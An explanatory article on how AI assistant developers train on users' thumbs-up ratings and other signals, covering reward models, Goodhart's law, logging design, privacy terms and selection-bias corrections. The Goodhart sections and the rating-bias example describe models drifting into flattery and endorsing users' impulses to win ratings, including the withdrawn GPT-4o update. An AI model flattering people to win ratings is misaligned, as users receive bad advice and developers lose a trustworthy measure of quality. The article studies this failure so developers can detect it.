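# Learning from logged user ratings in deployed AI assistants, and how optimising them goes wrong

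## How user ratings change a deployed assistant

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude let people rate replies, usually with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under each one. Their developers can train later versions on those ratings, so one person's click can slightly change what other people read weeks later. A *user signal* is anything the product records about how someone responded to a reply. *Explicit feedback* is a rating the person chose to give. *Implicit feedback* is what developers infer from what the person wrote or did next, such as copying the answer or asking the same question again in an annoyed tone.

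Companies routinely ask users to rate AI output. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, examined 32 products that do this, from ChatGPT and Gemini to Amazon's shopping assistant. It is harder to see from outside how companies use the ratings, but some describe it. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that when a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even if the user has otherwise opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar policy, with storage for up to five years. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chat model to earn more heart reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, which makes a coding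 assistant, describes a model that the company can retrain on users' responses several times a day.

### One thumbs-up, from click to new version

Suppose a user asks an assistant how to get candle wax out of a wool rug. The assistant suggests brown paper and a warm iron, the wax comes out, and the user presses thumbs-up.

In reinforcement learning (training by trial and score), the model that wrote the answer is called a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible reply a probability in each context. For the rug question, the policy might give the paper-and-iron answer a probability of 60% and an answer about solvents 40%. A real model spreads its probability over an enormous number of wordings, and training shifts those probabilities.

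The product logs the conversation, the reply and the user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but developers don't train on the raw log. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) documents 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Daily traffic was far too large to use in full. The team filtered it for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicate prompts, and capped each character's share of the conversations at 3%.

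The developers must then turn the log into a *reward*, the number that training is meant to increase. If they count a thumbs-up as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0, the rug answer gets a reward of 1. But training also requires scores for enormous numbers of replies that no user has seen, so the developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the rating a reply would get. Given the rug question and a new answer about ice cubes, it might return 0.07, meaning a 7% chance of a thumbs-up. Nie and colleagues built such predictors for several signals, including a thumbs-up and whether the user wrote again within ten minutes.

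To update the assistant, developers have it write replies to a large set of prompts and score them with the reward model. The training algorithm then makes high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar process for updating ChatGPT, except that the score combines many signals, including whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The weights on these signals shape the assistant's behaviour.

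A reward model is most reliable on replies that resemble the ones it learned from. For this reason developers usually charge the policy for straying. The charge depends on the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the trained model's distribution of replies has moved from the starting model's:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the conversation, y runs over the possible replies, π is the trained policy and π₀ the starting one. If the starting model split its probability evenly between two answers, moving to 60–40 gives a divergence of about 0.02, and moving to 90–10 gives about 0.37. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence. A large β keeps the trained model close to the starting one, while a small β lets it move further away to score higher on the reward model.

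*On-policy data* comes from the model now in training, while *off-policy data* comes from an older or different one. For example, a thumbs-up on a reply by version 8 is on-policy for training version 8 and off-policy for training version 9. Version 9 will write things that version 8 seldom wrote, and the log holds few ratings of those. A reward model partly helps, since it can score the new model's replies, but it was still trained on earlier ratings. Nie and colleagues rebuilt part of their training set from the latest traffic with every update. Cursor cuts the whole cycle to about five hours, partly to keep its data on-policy.

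A new version has to win a comparison before release. After checking it on fixed prompts, companies typically run an *A/B test*, a trial in which they randomly assign users to different versions and compare how those users respond. If 5.4% of replies earn a thumbs-up in one group and 5.0% in the other, and chance is an unlikely explanation, the first version is ahead on that measure. Meta's tests ran for seven days, usually with 10% of traffic on the new model and 10% on the current one, and compared how many people engaged with the characters and how much they did so. Of the eight models the team deployed after the public launch, seven showed gains. A company then serves the winner to everyone and collects new ratings. Because users are now rating a different model's replies, the next round of the loop starts from different data.

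### Paid annotators and ordinary users

The usual way to train an assistant on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the judgments come from people the developer hires. The method was in use before developers applied it to users' clicks. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had labelers pick the best of four replies to the same prompt, fitted a reward model to the choices, and tuned the language model against it with a KL penalty. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a similar method at OpenAI to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with a reward model that learned from comparisons between two outputs.

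Comparisons have a convenient mathematics. The common Bradley–Terry model, which Nie and colleagues also use for their annotators' choices, gives each reply a score r and sets the probability that a judge prefers reply A to reply B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, A wins about 73% of the time. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Severe and generous annotators both have to choose between A and B, so how harshly or generously they rate in general doesn't affect the choice.

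A thumbs-up reflects both the quality of the reply and the user's readiness to click. Users normally see only one reply, so the rating doesn't show whether they would have preferred another. Most replies get no rating. Han and colleagues found a heart on roughly one in a thousand of the Meta assistant's messages. Annotators work from guidelines, often after a qualifying task, whereas users get only an icon and may press it by mistake, out of politeness or as a joke.

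Against all that stands one large advantage. The person who rates the reply is the person it affects. The owner of the rug knows whether the wax came out, which an annotator reading the same exchange can only guess. (The owner may also enjoy hearing that the rug is lovely, and the annotator has no such stake.)

Han and colleagues base their case for user ratings on this difference in position. Annotators apply rules that researchers wrote, so a model that pleases them satisfies the researchers' idea of a good answer, but many users of a mass product will want something else. Frik and colleagues add that user feedback is cheap, plentiful, tied to real situations and "potentially more representative" than annotators' judgments. The word "potentially" is needed because few users give ratings. Cost is still a strong argument for user ratings, since a company with a running product gets them as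 a by-product. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes collecting annotators' preferences as one of the most opaque parts of the process, requiring either a specialist data firm or a sizeable hired workforce, and notes that many new projects use no human data at all.

### BlenderBot, an early trial

In August 2022, before most people had used a chatbot of this kind, Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a conversational model with 175 billion parameters, to adults in the United States. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued in *BlenderBot 3* that data from paid crowdworkers does not ultimately scale and may miss what real users care about, so they advocated public deployment. They planned to retrain the model in large successive batches, and it did not change while people talked to it.

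The successor, BlenderBot 3x, came a year later. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports in detail how useful the users' ratings were. In about 228,000 conversations, 31% of users gave at least one thumbs up or down, but these ratings covered under 5% of the bot's messages and were split about evenly between up and down. An automatic classifier flagged around 30% of participants for baiting the bot or sending it toxic messages.

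The team asked crowdworkers to judge a sample of the same messages. They called 90% of the liked messages good, compared with 82% of the unrated ones, so a thumbs-up was informative. Dislikes were harder to interpret, since the crowdworkers approved of 53% of the messages that users had marked as nonsensical.

Xu and colleagues then trained reward models on each kind of label. A model trained on about 94,000 thumbs ratings from users told good replies from bad with 80.7% accuracy. One trained on about 23,000 crowdworker labels reached 88.8%, and one trained on both sets reached 89.2% after the team dropped users whose ratings looked unreliable. The test favours the crowdworker labels, because annotators also supplied the answers that counted as correct. Even so, the users' ratings added very little to the paid labels.

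A further experiment, on a smaller version of the bot, shows why the training loop includes a reward model. The team measured how closely the wording of the bot's replies matched reference replies from the research lab. The untouched model scored 16.5, and training it directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings lowered the score to 15.2. When the team first trained a reward model on those ratings and used it to label every bot message in the log, the score was 16.8. This is only slightly above the untouched model's score, but the gap between the two training methods is fairly wide, probably because a reward model fills in missing ratings and reduces the effect of some inaccurate ones.

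Evaluators rated 94.4% of the finished BlenderBot 3x's replies as good, up from 85.3%. Its training also used crowdworker labels and separate safety data, so user ratings can explain only part of the improvement. In later work at Meta, Nie and colleagues had millions of real conversations to draw on, but kept annotators' preferences as their main reward because user signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. They used only two of their signal predictors, those for a thumbs-up and a continued conversation, and only to help choose training examples.

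### The rating as a proxy

More data can partly correct for noise in user ratings, but a deeper worry would remain even if every user rated carefully every time. The developer wants people to get the help they need, but can only count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training therefore optimises the thumbs-up rate as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal.

The standard name for the danger is *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once they are used for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the idea through a reformulation by Keith Hoskin to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose 1997 version is the one people quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*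 (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a more exact definition, in which a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation itself destroys the statistical relationship between the goal and the proxy, and distinguishes four ways this can happen.

In an invented example, 70% of a home-repair assistant's replies are correct, and users give 6% of these a thumbs-up. Another 25% are plainly wrong, and 2% of these get a thumbs-up. The remaining 5% are flattering replies, which are also wrong but warmly praise the user's plan, and 9% of these get a thumbs-up. Correct replies in the log earn a thumbs-up about twice as often as incorrect ones, so the rating looks like a reasonable proxy for correctness. Light training on it, with a strong KL penalty, might shift the mix to 78% correct, 8% plainly wrong and 14% flattering. The thumbs-up rate rises from about 5% to 6%, and users get better help. The developers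 then relax the penalty and train harder. The plainly wrong replies almost disappear, and the mix settles at 41% correct and 59% flattering. The thumbs-up rate rises again, to nearly 8%, but most users now get bad advice.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the general case as M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. Selecting for a high M favours both real quality and a large discrepancy. In the example, the discrepancy is the effect of praise on ratings from people who have just received a wrong answer. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation only stops helping the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. In their model, if very large discrepancies are common enough relative to very large values of the goal, the options with the highest M are worse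 than those with a more moderate M.

*Over-optimisation* is training past the point where raising the proxy score stops bringing more of what the developer wanted. Developers can't detect that point from the thumbs-up rate, because the rate rises both before and after it. If they chose between versions by counting thumbs in an A/B test, they would pick the flattering home-repair assistant over both earlier versions. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, after test users had seemed to like it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days because it flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses.

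## What to record and what each signal measures

A developer who records only thumbs ratings has no other signal to check a misleading thumbs-up rate against. Most products can record other signals, such as the wording of the user's next message and whether the user is still using the product a month later. These are all proxies too, but they go wrong for different reasons. For example, a flattering reply may earn a thumbs-up without increasing the number of users who return.

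| Signal | How common | How soon | What it tracks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs | Under 5% of messages in the BlenderBot 3x data | Seconds to minutes | Whether the reply pleased someone enough to click | Errors the user can't see; the views of people who never click |
| Emoji reactions | A heart on about 1 in 1,000 of the Meta assistant's messages | Seconds | Delight, warmth, amusement | Plain usefulness, which seldom moves anyone to send a heart |
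| Side-by-side choices | Only when the product shows two replies | Seconds, after extra reading | Which of two replies the user prefers | Whether either reply was any good |
| Session surveys | Only when the product asks and the user answers | End of the session | Satisfaction with the whole exchange | Which reply caused it; people who left early |
| Accepted or surviving edits | Most suggestions in coding and writing tools | Seconds for acceptance, days or weeks for survival | Whether the user could use the work | Faults nobody has found yet |
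| Rephrased requests | Some failed replies; developers need a classifier to find them | The next message | A reply that missed the request | Users who give up without a word |
| Conversation length | Every conversation | When the user stops writing | How long the user stayed involved | Whether the user stayed from interest or because nothing worked |
| Return visits | Every user the product can recognise | Days to a month | Whether the product is worth coming back to | Which reply mattered; habit and dependence |

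Users give the fastest signals before they know whether the advice worked. Someone who asks how to get wax out of a rug may press thumbs-up after reading the answer but before trying it. Return visits come late enough to reflect the result, but a user who is still active after a month has read dozens of replies, and the logs don't show which of them influenced the decision to return.

Signals that a product records for everyone avoid the problem of low response but are harder to interpret. A conversation about getting wax out of a rug, for example, can be short because the first attempt worked or long because the user scorched the rug. Whether users keep or edit the assistant's output is easier to interpret, since a programmer who keeps a suggested function for a month has probably run it. But this signal exists only where the assistant produces something the user keeps inside the product.

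### Star ratings and searches on eBay

*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) is an early comparison of explicit and implicit feedback on product titles that eBay had translated from English into Spanish. Shoppers could hover over a title to see the original, then give the translation one to five stars. They gave about 148,000 ratings to 69,412 titles, and more than half of the titles averaged five stars.

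These ratings contained almost no information about translation quality. Three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again, and their average ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Shoppers gave one title, for a packet of bean seeds, an average of 1.0, while the annotators gave it 4.66. Kreutzer and colleagues suspected that shoppers were partly rating the picture, the product or the purchase. The annotators also barely agreed with each other, so part of the problem was the task itself. Many titles are just strings of keywords, and their translations are hard to judge.

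The implicit signal came from searches. When a shopper typed a query in Spanish, eBay translated it into English, found matching products and translated their titles back into Spanish. If the shopper clicked on a title, the team stored it with the query, and after filtering they had about 164,000 examples. They scored each translation by the share of the shopper's search words that appeared in it. For example, if the search was "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and the translated title contained "bicicleta" but used "cerradura" for "lock", the title would score 0.5.

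The team measured translation quality with BLEU, a score for how closely a translation's wording matches a reference. The starting model scored 28.4. Using the stars directly as rewards gave 28.2, and so did using the same stars shuffled at random. A second method added a reward model to fill in the missing stars. The predicted rating rose, but BLEU stayed at 28.4 and the translations needed about a tenth more correction. The reward model had overrated translations with serious faults, and training had favoured them.

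The model did improve when the team ignored the stars and trained it on all the logged translations, scoring 34.5. Restricting the training to five-star titles made no significant difference, so exposure to product titles was enough. Rewarding search words also gave 34.5, and raised the share of search words in the translations to 68%, from 63% for a model trained on the same log without that reward. The advantage of the implicit signal was therefore mostly in the share of search words, which the training had rewarded. The team also had to mix in ordinary training, because the model would otherwise have learned to write titles containing only search words.

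*Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) also described eBay shoppers' star ratings as too noisy to improve translation, and used feedback on parts of a translation instead. Later work on chat assistants has been more favourable to explicit ratings. In the BlenderBot 3x trial, crowdworkers approved of liked messages more often than unrated ones, and Han and colleagues at Meta later trained a model directly to earn heart reactions. Ratings are probably more useful in chat because users are rating answers to their own questions, whereas the eBay shoppers were rating translations of strangers' advertisements.

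### Conversation length at Chai

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried to make these chatbots more engaging, and measured success by conversation length and the rate at which users returned.

The chatbot itself stayed unchanged. For each message, it drafted four replies, a small reward model scored them, and the user saw the highest-scoring one. The reward model's labels came from the app's logs. One kind of label marked a reply as good if the user kept writing, another marked it as bad if the user pressed the button for a new reply, and a third came from star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies.

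In a thirty-day A/B test, the team gave each group of new users a chatbot with one of three reward models or with no reward model. The changes are relative to the group whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of replies regenerated | Users retained at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
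| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points either way, so the first row's retention is lower than that of the other two by more than chance would explain. The reward model that produced the longest conversations improved retention the least. This affects how teams choose between versions, because they can measure length within hours but need a month to measure retention. In most of their tests, Irvine and colleagues tracked conversation length over twelve hours and measured retention only when a version beat the previous best on length. Under that rule, the model in the second row would probably never have reached a retention test.

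The star ratings helped less. Of the users who answered, 84% gave the maximum of four stars, so most of the information was in the few lower ratings. A reward model trained to predict four stars lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which is within the margin of error, while one trained to predict three or more lengthened them by 9.8%.

Conversation length also depends on things other than the reply's content, such as how quickly it arrives. When the team added a one-second delay, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. If a slow, careful model is compared with a fast one on this measure, the result will partly reflect the difference in speed.

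For an assistant that people use to get things done, the labels have a worse flaw. Every conversation has a last reply, and the "user continues" label always counts it as a failure. In the rug conversation, the last reply is the one that got the wax out. Chai's measures suit a company that sells entertainment, and even there they can't separate people who enjoy the app from people who have trouble leaving it. (The paper also has an unfilled "X" in place of several numbers, so its smaller findings deserve some caution.)

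Later teams relied less on continued conversation. Nie and colleagues, who worked on a similar product, Meta's characters, used a predictor of continued conversation only to help choose training examples. Han and colleagues chose the heart reaction as their signal after checking which signals correlated with users returning.

### A complete log entry

A signal is useful for training only if the developer stored it with the circumstances of the reply. The invented entry below records the rug conversation.

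| Field | Example | What developers can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reply ID | r-48213 | Attach a later signal to the right reply |
| Context | Every message up to the question about wax | Judge whether the reply answered the question |
| Reply | The paper-and-iron answer, exactly as the user saw it | Learn what earned the rating |
| Model version | Version 8, with its sampling settings | Compare versions, or separate on-policy from off-policy data |
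| System prompt | Home-help instructions, revision 31 | Tell a change in the model from a change in its instructions |
| Probability of the reply | Logarithm −44.6 | Estimate from this log how another model would have done |
| Alternatives shown | None | Know whether the user was choosing between replies or judging one |
| Signal | Thumbs-up | Learn anything about the user's response |
| Time of signal | 14 minutes after the reply | Give every version the same time to collect ratings |
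| Rating possible | Yes, the buttons were visible | Tell a user who chose not to rate from one who couldn't |

The system prompt is the standing instructions a developer gives the model before the user's first message. Teams change it often. If someone adds "be encouraging" to it the same week version 9 goes out, and the thumbs-up rate rises, a log without this field can't show which change was responsible.

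A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a probability. The probability of the whole reply is the product of these. If the rug answer is 200 tokens long and each had a probability of 0.8, the product is 0.8²⁰⁰, or about 4 in 10²⁰. Computers handle numbers this small badly, so developers store the natural logarithm, which is −44.6. They can then estimate how another model would have done without showing its replies to anyone, by weighting each logged rating by the probability the other model gives the same reply, divided by the original model's probability.

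This practice is older than chat assistants. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, describe Microsoft's Decision Service, a system that learns from users' responses which option to show them. On the MSN home page it chose the top news stories, and in one section of the page it raised the click rate by more than 25% over the order that human editors had picked. For each decision it stores four things:

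(x, a, r, p)

Here x is the context, such as the reader's location and past clicks; a is the story the system chose; r is the reward, 1 for a click and 0 for none; and p is the probability with which the system chose that story. For p to be useful, the system has to vary its choices. If it always showed sport to young men, the log would contain no evidence about what else they might have read. On MSN it therefore picked a story at random about a third of the time. A language model that samples its wording already varies its replies, though it may rarely produce a completely different answer.

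Agarwal and colleagues insist that the system record the context x, the action a and its probability p at the moment of the decision, because reconstructing them later introduces errors that are hard to notice. They measured the effect of such errors by deliberately corrupting a day of MSN data. With correct records, performance estimated from the training data was within 5% of that on separate test data. When they overrode 10% of the choices but kept the old probabilities, as happens when an editor pins a story to the page, the two estimates differed by a factor of 3. Replacing the browsing history in a fifth of the records made them differ by a factor of 1.2. The largest difference, a factor of 8.7, came from including the system's choice in the context as if it had been known beforehand.

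A safety filter may replace the model's draft with a stock refusal before the user sees it. If the log records only the draft, a thumbs-down on the refusal will be wrongly attributed to the draft. If the log records the refusal with the draft's probability, that probability is wrong for the text the user rated. It is safest to store both texts, mark which one the user saw, and exclude the entry from any calculation that needs the model's own probability.

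### Signals that arrive late

A log entry is incomplete when first written because the user hasn't responded yet. The Decision Service gives each decision a key and holds the entry open for a fixed time, which was ten minutes on MSN. If a click with the same key arrives in that time, the service adds it to the entry before passing the entry on for training.

Every log entry has to wait the same length of time before it enters the training data, even if its reward has already arrived. Otherwise, the quickest user reactions enter first and bias the model towards whatever prompts them. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which people click on at once. When the researchers let the clicks on two popular articles through early, the estimated performance was 1.3 times too high. In an assistant's log, a joke can get a heart within seconds, while a user may not rate good advice about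 a tax return until the tax office replies.

A long wait also makes the data stale. A model trained on one day of MSN data and not updated got 73% as many clicks as a freshly trained one on the second day, and 46% on the third. Questions to an assistant probably don't change as fast as the news, but each model update makes the old ratings more off-policy. The usual compromise is to give each signal its own window, perhaps a day for thumbs and thirty days for return visits, then train on the early signals and use the late ones to check the result. It also helps to add new signals to the entry without overwriting old ones, because a thumbs-up that changes to a thumbs-down two hours later is more informative than either rating alone.

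### Why silence needs its own value

If no reward arrives in time, the Decision Service can fill in a default, such as 0. This is reasonable for news, where the reward is a click and the absence of one within ten minutes is a real measurement. Doing the same for ratings is a mistake, because a user who was delighted with a response may have been too busy to press thumbs-up.

Suppose an assistant sends 10,000 replies, and 9,000 of them solve the user's problem. If users press thumbs-up on 2% of these and thumbs-down on 5% of the rest, the log contains 180 thumbs-up, 50 thumbs-down and 9,770 blanks. Storing the blanks as "bad" would label 98% of the replies as failures. A reward model trained on those labels would mostly learn which conversations people tend to rate. If people rate poems more readily than unit conversions, as they may well do, the model would score even a correct conversion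 below a mediocre poem.

Dropping the blanks does damage that is harder to notice. Of the replies with a rating, 78% have a thumbs-up, which understates the share of users who were helped because unhappy users click more often. Suppose version 9 helps as many people, but its wrong answers sound more convincing, so only 1% of the users who get a wrong answer press thumbs-down. Its log has 180 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, for an approval rate of 95%. A team that deleted the blanks would see a large improvement. If it kept them, it would also see that the number of ratings had fallen from 230 to 190 on the same traffic, and could ask why.

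A log should record silence as a third value, "no rating", and have a separate field for whether the user could have rated the reply. Some replies go out by voice or through another company's app that has no rating buttons, so silence there carries no information. Other gaps in the log need the same care. Cursor at first discarded its coding model's broken tool calls (failed attempts to run another program), so the model was not penalised for making them.

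### What users have agreed to

A complete log entry includes the user's conversation, so the developer's terms determine which entries it may keep and train on. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a rating lets the company use the whole conversation. Anthropic's privacy policy of September 10, 2026, as quoted by the tracking site ConductAtlas, still allows this. Anthropic excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless the user has copied it into the chat.

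Google's terms go further in one respect, because feedback on one answer can also give Google conversations about something else. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in October 2026, describes a setting called Keep activity, which controls whether Google saves a user's chats and trains on them. If a user has turned it off and then sends feedback, Google collects the user's chats from the last 24 hours, including any uploaded files and data from connected apps.

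Meta lists people's interactions with its AI features among its training data, whether or not anyone rates them. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, reports that the Facebook privacy policy of December 2025 also covers the feedback users give to the AI.

Storage periods differ too. Google keeps feedback that its staff have reviewed for up to three years, compared with Anthropic's five. Both companies unlink the feedback from the user's account, and Google keeps reviewed chats even if the user deletes their activity. OpenAI's article on training and Meta's page on training data don't specify a storage period for ratings.

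ChatGPT users opt out by switching off "Improve the model for everyone" under Data Controls. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* explains that the switch is on by default for personal accounts and affects only new conversations. Claude users choose in their Privacy Settings, and Anthropic (2025) required existing users to choose by October 8, 2025 if they wanted to keep using Claude. Gemini users turn off "Keep activity". Meta AI's options depend on where the user lives. Comparitech reports that people in the UK, the European Economic Area and Brazil can file an objection, which limits Meta's use of their data but doesn't end it.

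None of these settings reliably covers a rated conversation. Google, like OpenAI, makes feedback an exception to the opt-out, and Anthropic's terms for feedback don't exempt users who have declined training. Anthropic doesn't train on its commercial customers' data by default, but it may do so once someone presses a thumbs button, so an employee can share a company's conversation with one click. In OpenAI's Playground, a testing tool for programmers, the thumbs-down button appears only if the organisation has enabled it. Users can then send OpenAI the conversation up to that point, including uploaded files.

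These exceptions also distort the data. When a user has opted out, the terms allow the developer to train on the conversations that user rated but not on the unrated ones.

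## Correcting for who rates, who stays silent and which model was rated

Even a complete log can be misleading, because whether a user rates a reply depends partly on what they thought of it. People who rate replies tend to be unusually pleased or unusually annoyed, so the roughly 1% of replies that get a rating aren't a representative sample of the rest. Statisticians call such data *missing not at random*.

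The usual remedy is to give a rating more weight the less likely it was to be logged. This likelihood, called the rating's *propensity*, depends on how likely the older model was to produce the reply and how likely the user was to rate it. Developers can correct for either factor or both.

### How the worse model gets the better ratings

Suppose a company gives two models 10,000 chats each. Model A satisfies 80% of its users and model B satisfies 70%. Dissatisfied users press thumbs-down 2% of the time with either model. Satisfied users press thumbs-up 1% of the time with A but 3% of the time with B, because B flatters them.

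| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 8,000 | 7,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 80 | 210 |
| Dissatisfied users | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Thumbs-down | 40 | 60 |
| Thumbs-up as a share of ratings | 67% | 78% |

B is ten points worse than A, but its ratings make it look eleven points better. The ranking is reversed because satisfied users rate B more often than A. More traffic wouldn't help, since a million chats would give the same percentages with more confidence. If satisfied users had rated B only 1% of the time, B would have received 70 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down, or 54%. A would then have correctly stayed ahead, although both scores would still have been too low.

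To correct the counts, the company divides each by the rate at which those users rate. A's 80 thumbs-up become 80 / 0.01 = 8,000 satisfied users, and B's 210 become 210 / 0.03 = 7,000. The general form of this *inverse propensity* estimate is

estimated average = (1/N) · Σ rᵢ / pᵢ

Here N is the number of chats, including those without a rating. The sum runs over the rated chats, rᵢ is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, and pᵢ is the probability that the user in chat i would leave a rating. In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) applied the method to recommender systems, where people mostly rate the films and songs they expected to like. They proved that the estimate is right on average if every pᵢ is correct and none is zero.

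The same weights work in training. Schnabel and colleagues tested this on song ratings from Yahoo, where 15,400 users had rated songs they chose and 5,400 of them had also rated ten songs picked at random. A model trained on the self-chosen ratings predicted the random ones with a mean squared error of 1.89. Weighting each training example by 1/pᵢ cut the error to 0.99.

The bias can be large in assistants. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed language model whose ratings implied that 34% of its replies were good, while a corrected estimate was 83%. (The corrected figure comes from an earlier version of their method, so it may be off too.) Unhappy users of that model were the ones who tended to leave ratings. *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback* found the opposite on eBay, where traders were more likely to leave feedback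 when satisfied. A developer therefore has to measure the bias in its own product, because the direction can differ between products.

### Learning how often people rate

The log alone doesn't reveal the rating rates. For each model, it gives the developer two numbers, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts, from which to work out three: the share of satisfied users and the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users rate. Model A's 80 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down in 10,000 chats fit all of these cases equally well:

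| Share of users satisfied | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 95% | 0.84% | 8.0% |

The missing information has to come from outside the log. One source is a survey of randomly chosen users, which estimates the share who were satisfied. Schnabel and colleagues then obtain the rating rate from Bayes' rule:

P(rates | satisfied) = P(satisfied | rates) · P(rates) / P(satisfied)

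For model B, 78% of ratings are thumbs-up and 2.7% of chats get a rating. If 70% of surveyed users were satisfied, the chance that a satisfied user leaves a rating is 0.78 × 0.027 / 0.70, or about 3%. In the Yahoo test, the random sample for this step had about 2,700 ratings, compared with over 300,000 ratings that users chose to give.

The survey works only if most of the people asked respond. If only 5% of users answer a pop-up, they are another self-selected sample. Annotators can instead judge a random sample of chats, including the dull ones, but they can't tell whether the assistant's advice worked when the user tried it.

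If a survey finds that 70% of B's users were satisfied, dividing B's ratings by rates estimated from that survey just gives 70% again. The correction is useful for questions the survey is too small to settle. Four hundred answers are too few to measure how well B handles tax questions in Portuguese, but there might be enough ratings to do so, if people rate those chats about as often as others. The rates are also needed to weight the training data, and they may remain valid for some weeks after the survey.

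If a team guesses the rates instead, a small error can change which model comes out ahead. Suppose it guesses that B's satisfied users rate 2.5% of the time, when the truth is 3%. It will estimate 210 / 0.025 = 8,400 satisfied users and put B ahead of A. The team can partly check its guesses by seeing whether the corrected numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied users add up to the number of chats. Here they add up to 11,400 instead of 10,000, so at least one guess is wrong. But if the team has also guessed 3.75% for dissatisfied users, the total is exactly 10,000 and the check doesn't reveal the error.

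Morandi and Viswanathan at Cisco tested several ways of using assumptions to make up for the missing information. They took about 10,000 replies on 18 topics from a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored every reply, and treated those scores as the truth. By that measure, 62% of the replies were good. They then simulated users who rated selectively, with dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, depending on the topic.

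| Assumption about who rates | Estimated share of good replies |
|---|---|
| Everyone rates equally often | 26% |
| Rating rates differ only by topic | 38% |
| Satisfied and dissatisfied users rate at different rates, the same in every topic | 85% |
| Both rates vary by topic, near values set in advance | 55% |

The second row shows a common correction, in which the developer weights each topic's approval rate by that topic's share of traffic so that heavily rated topics don't dominate. This corrects for differences in how often users rate each topic, but not for differences in how often happy and unhappy users rate within a topic. The third row overshoots because no single pair of rates fits all 18 topics.

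The method in the last row assumed in advance that satisfied users rate about 7% of the time and dissatisfied users about two and a half times as often. It gave a wide uncertainty range, from 38% to 72%, and in 50 repeats with new simulated users the range always included the true value. But the assumption was unusually accurate, because the simulated satisfied users did rate 7% of the time on average. When the researchers made satisfied and dissatisfied users equally likely to rate, the method missed by 12.5 points and the uncorrected average by only 2.5.

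Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting these values once and keeping them across model versions for as long as the rating buttons stay the same. That would fail on model B, because its flattery changes how often satisfied users click even though the buttons are the same. Applying A's rates to B's log gives an impossible 21,000 satisfied users in 10,000 chats. A smaller change in rating habits would give a wrong but believable number, and the error would go unnoticed. Measuring the rates again for every version is safer, or at least comparing the corrected figure with human judgments of a random sample, which Morandi and Viswanathan also recommend.

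### Ratings of an older model's replies

Even if every user rated every reply, the log would still be off-policy for the next version. Researchers call ratings that cover only the replies users saw *bandit feedback*, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", whose player learns what the chosen lever pays but nothing about the others. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, worked out how to learn from logs of this kind. Their starting point is the inverse propensity estimate, with the old model's choice of reply in place of the user's choice to rate:

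V(π) = (1/n) · Σ rᵢ · π(yᵢ|xᵢ) / pᵢ

Here π is the new model, xᵢ is the conversation, yᵢ is the reply the user saw, rᵢ is the rating and pᵢ is the old model's probability of giving that reply. If the new model is twice as likely as the old one to give a reply, that reply's rating counts double.

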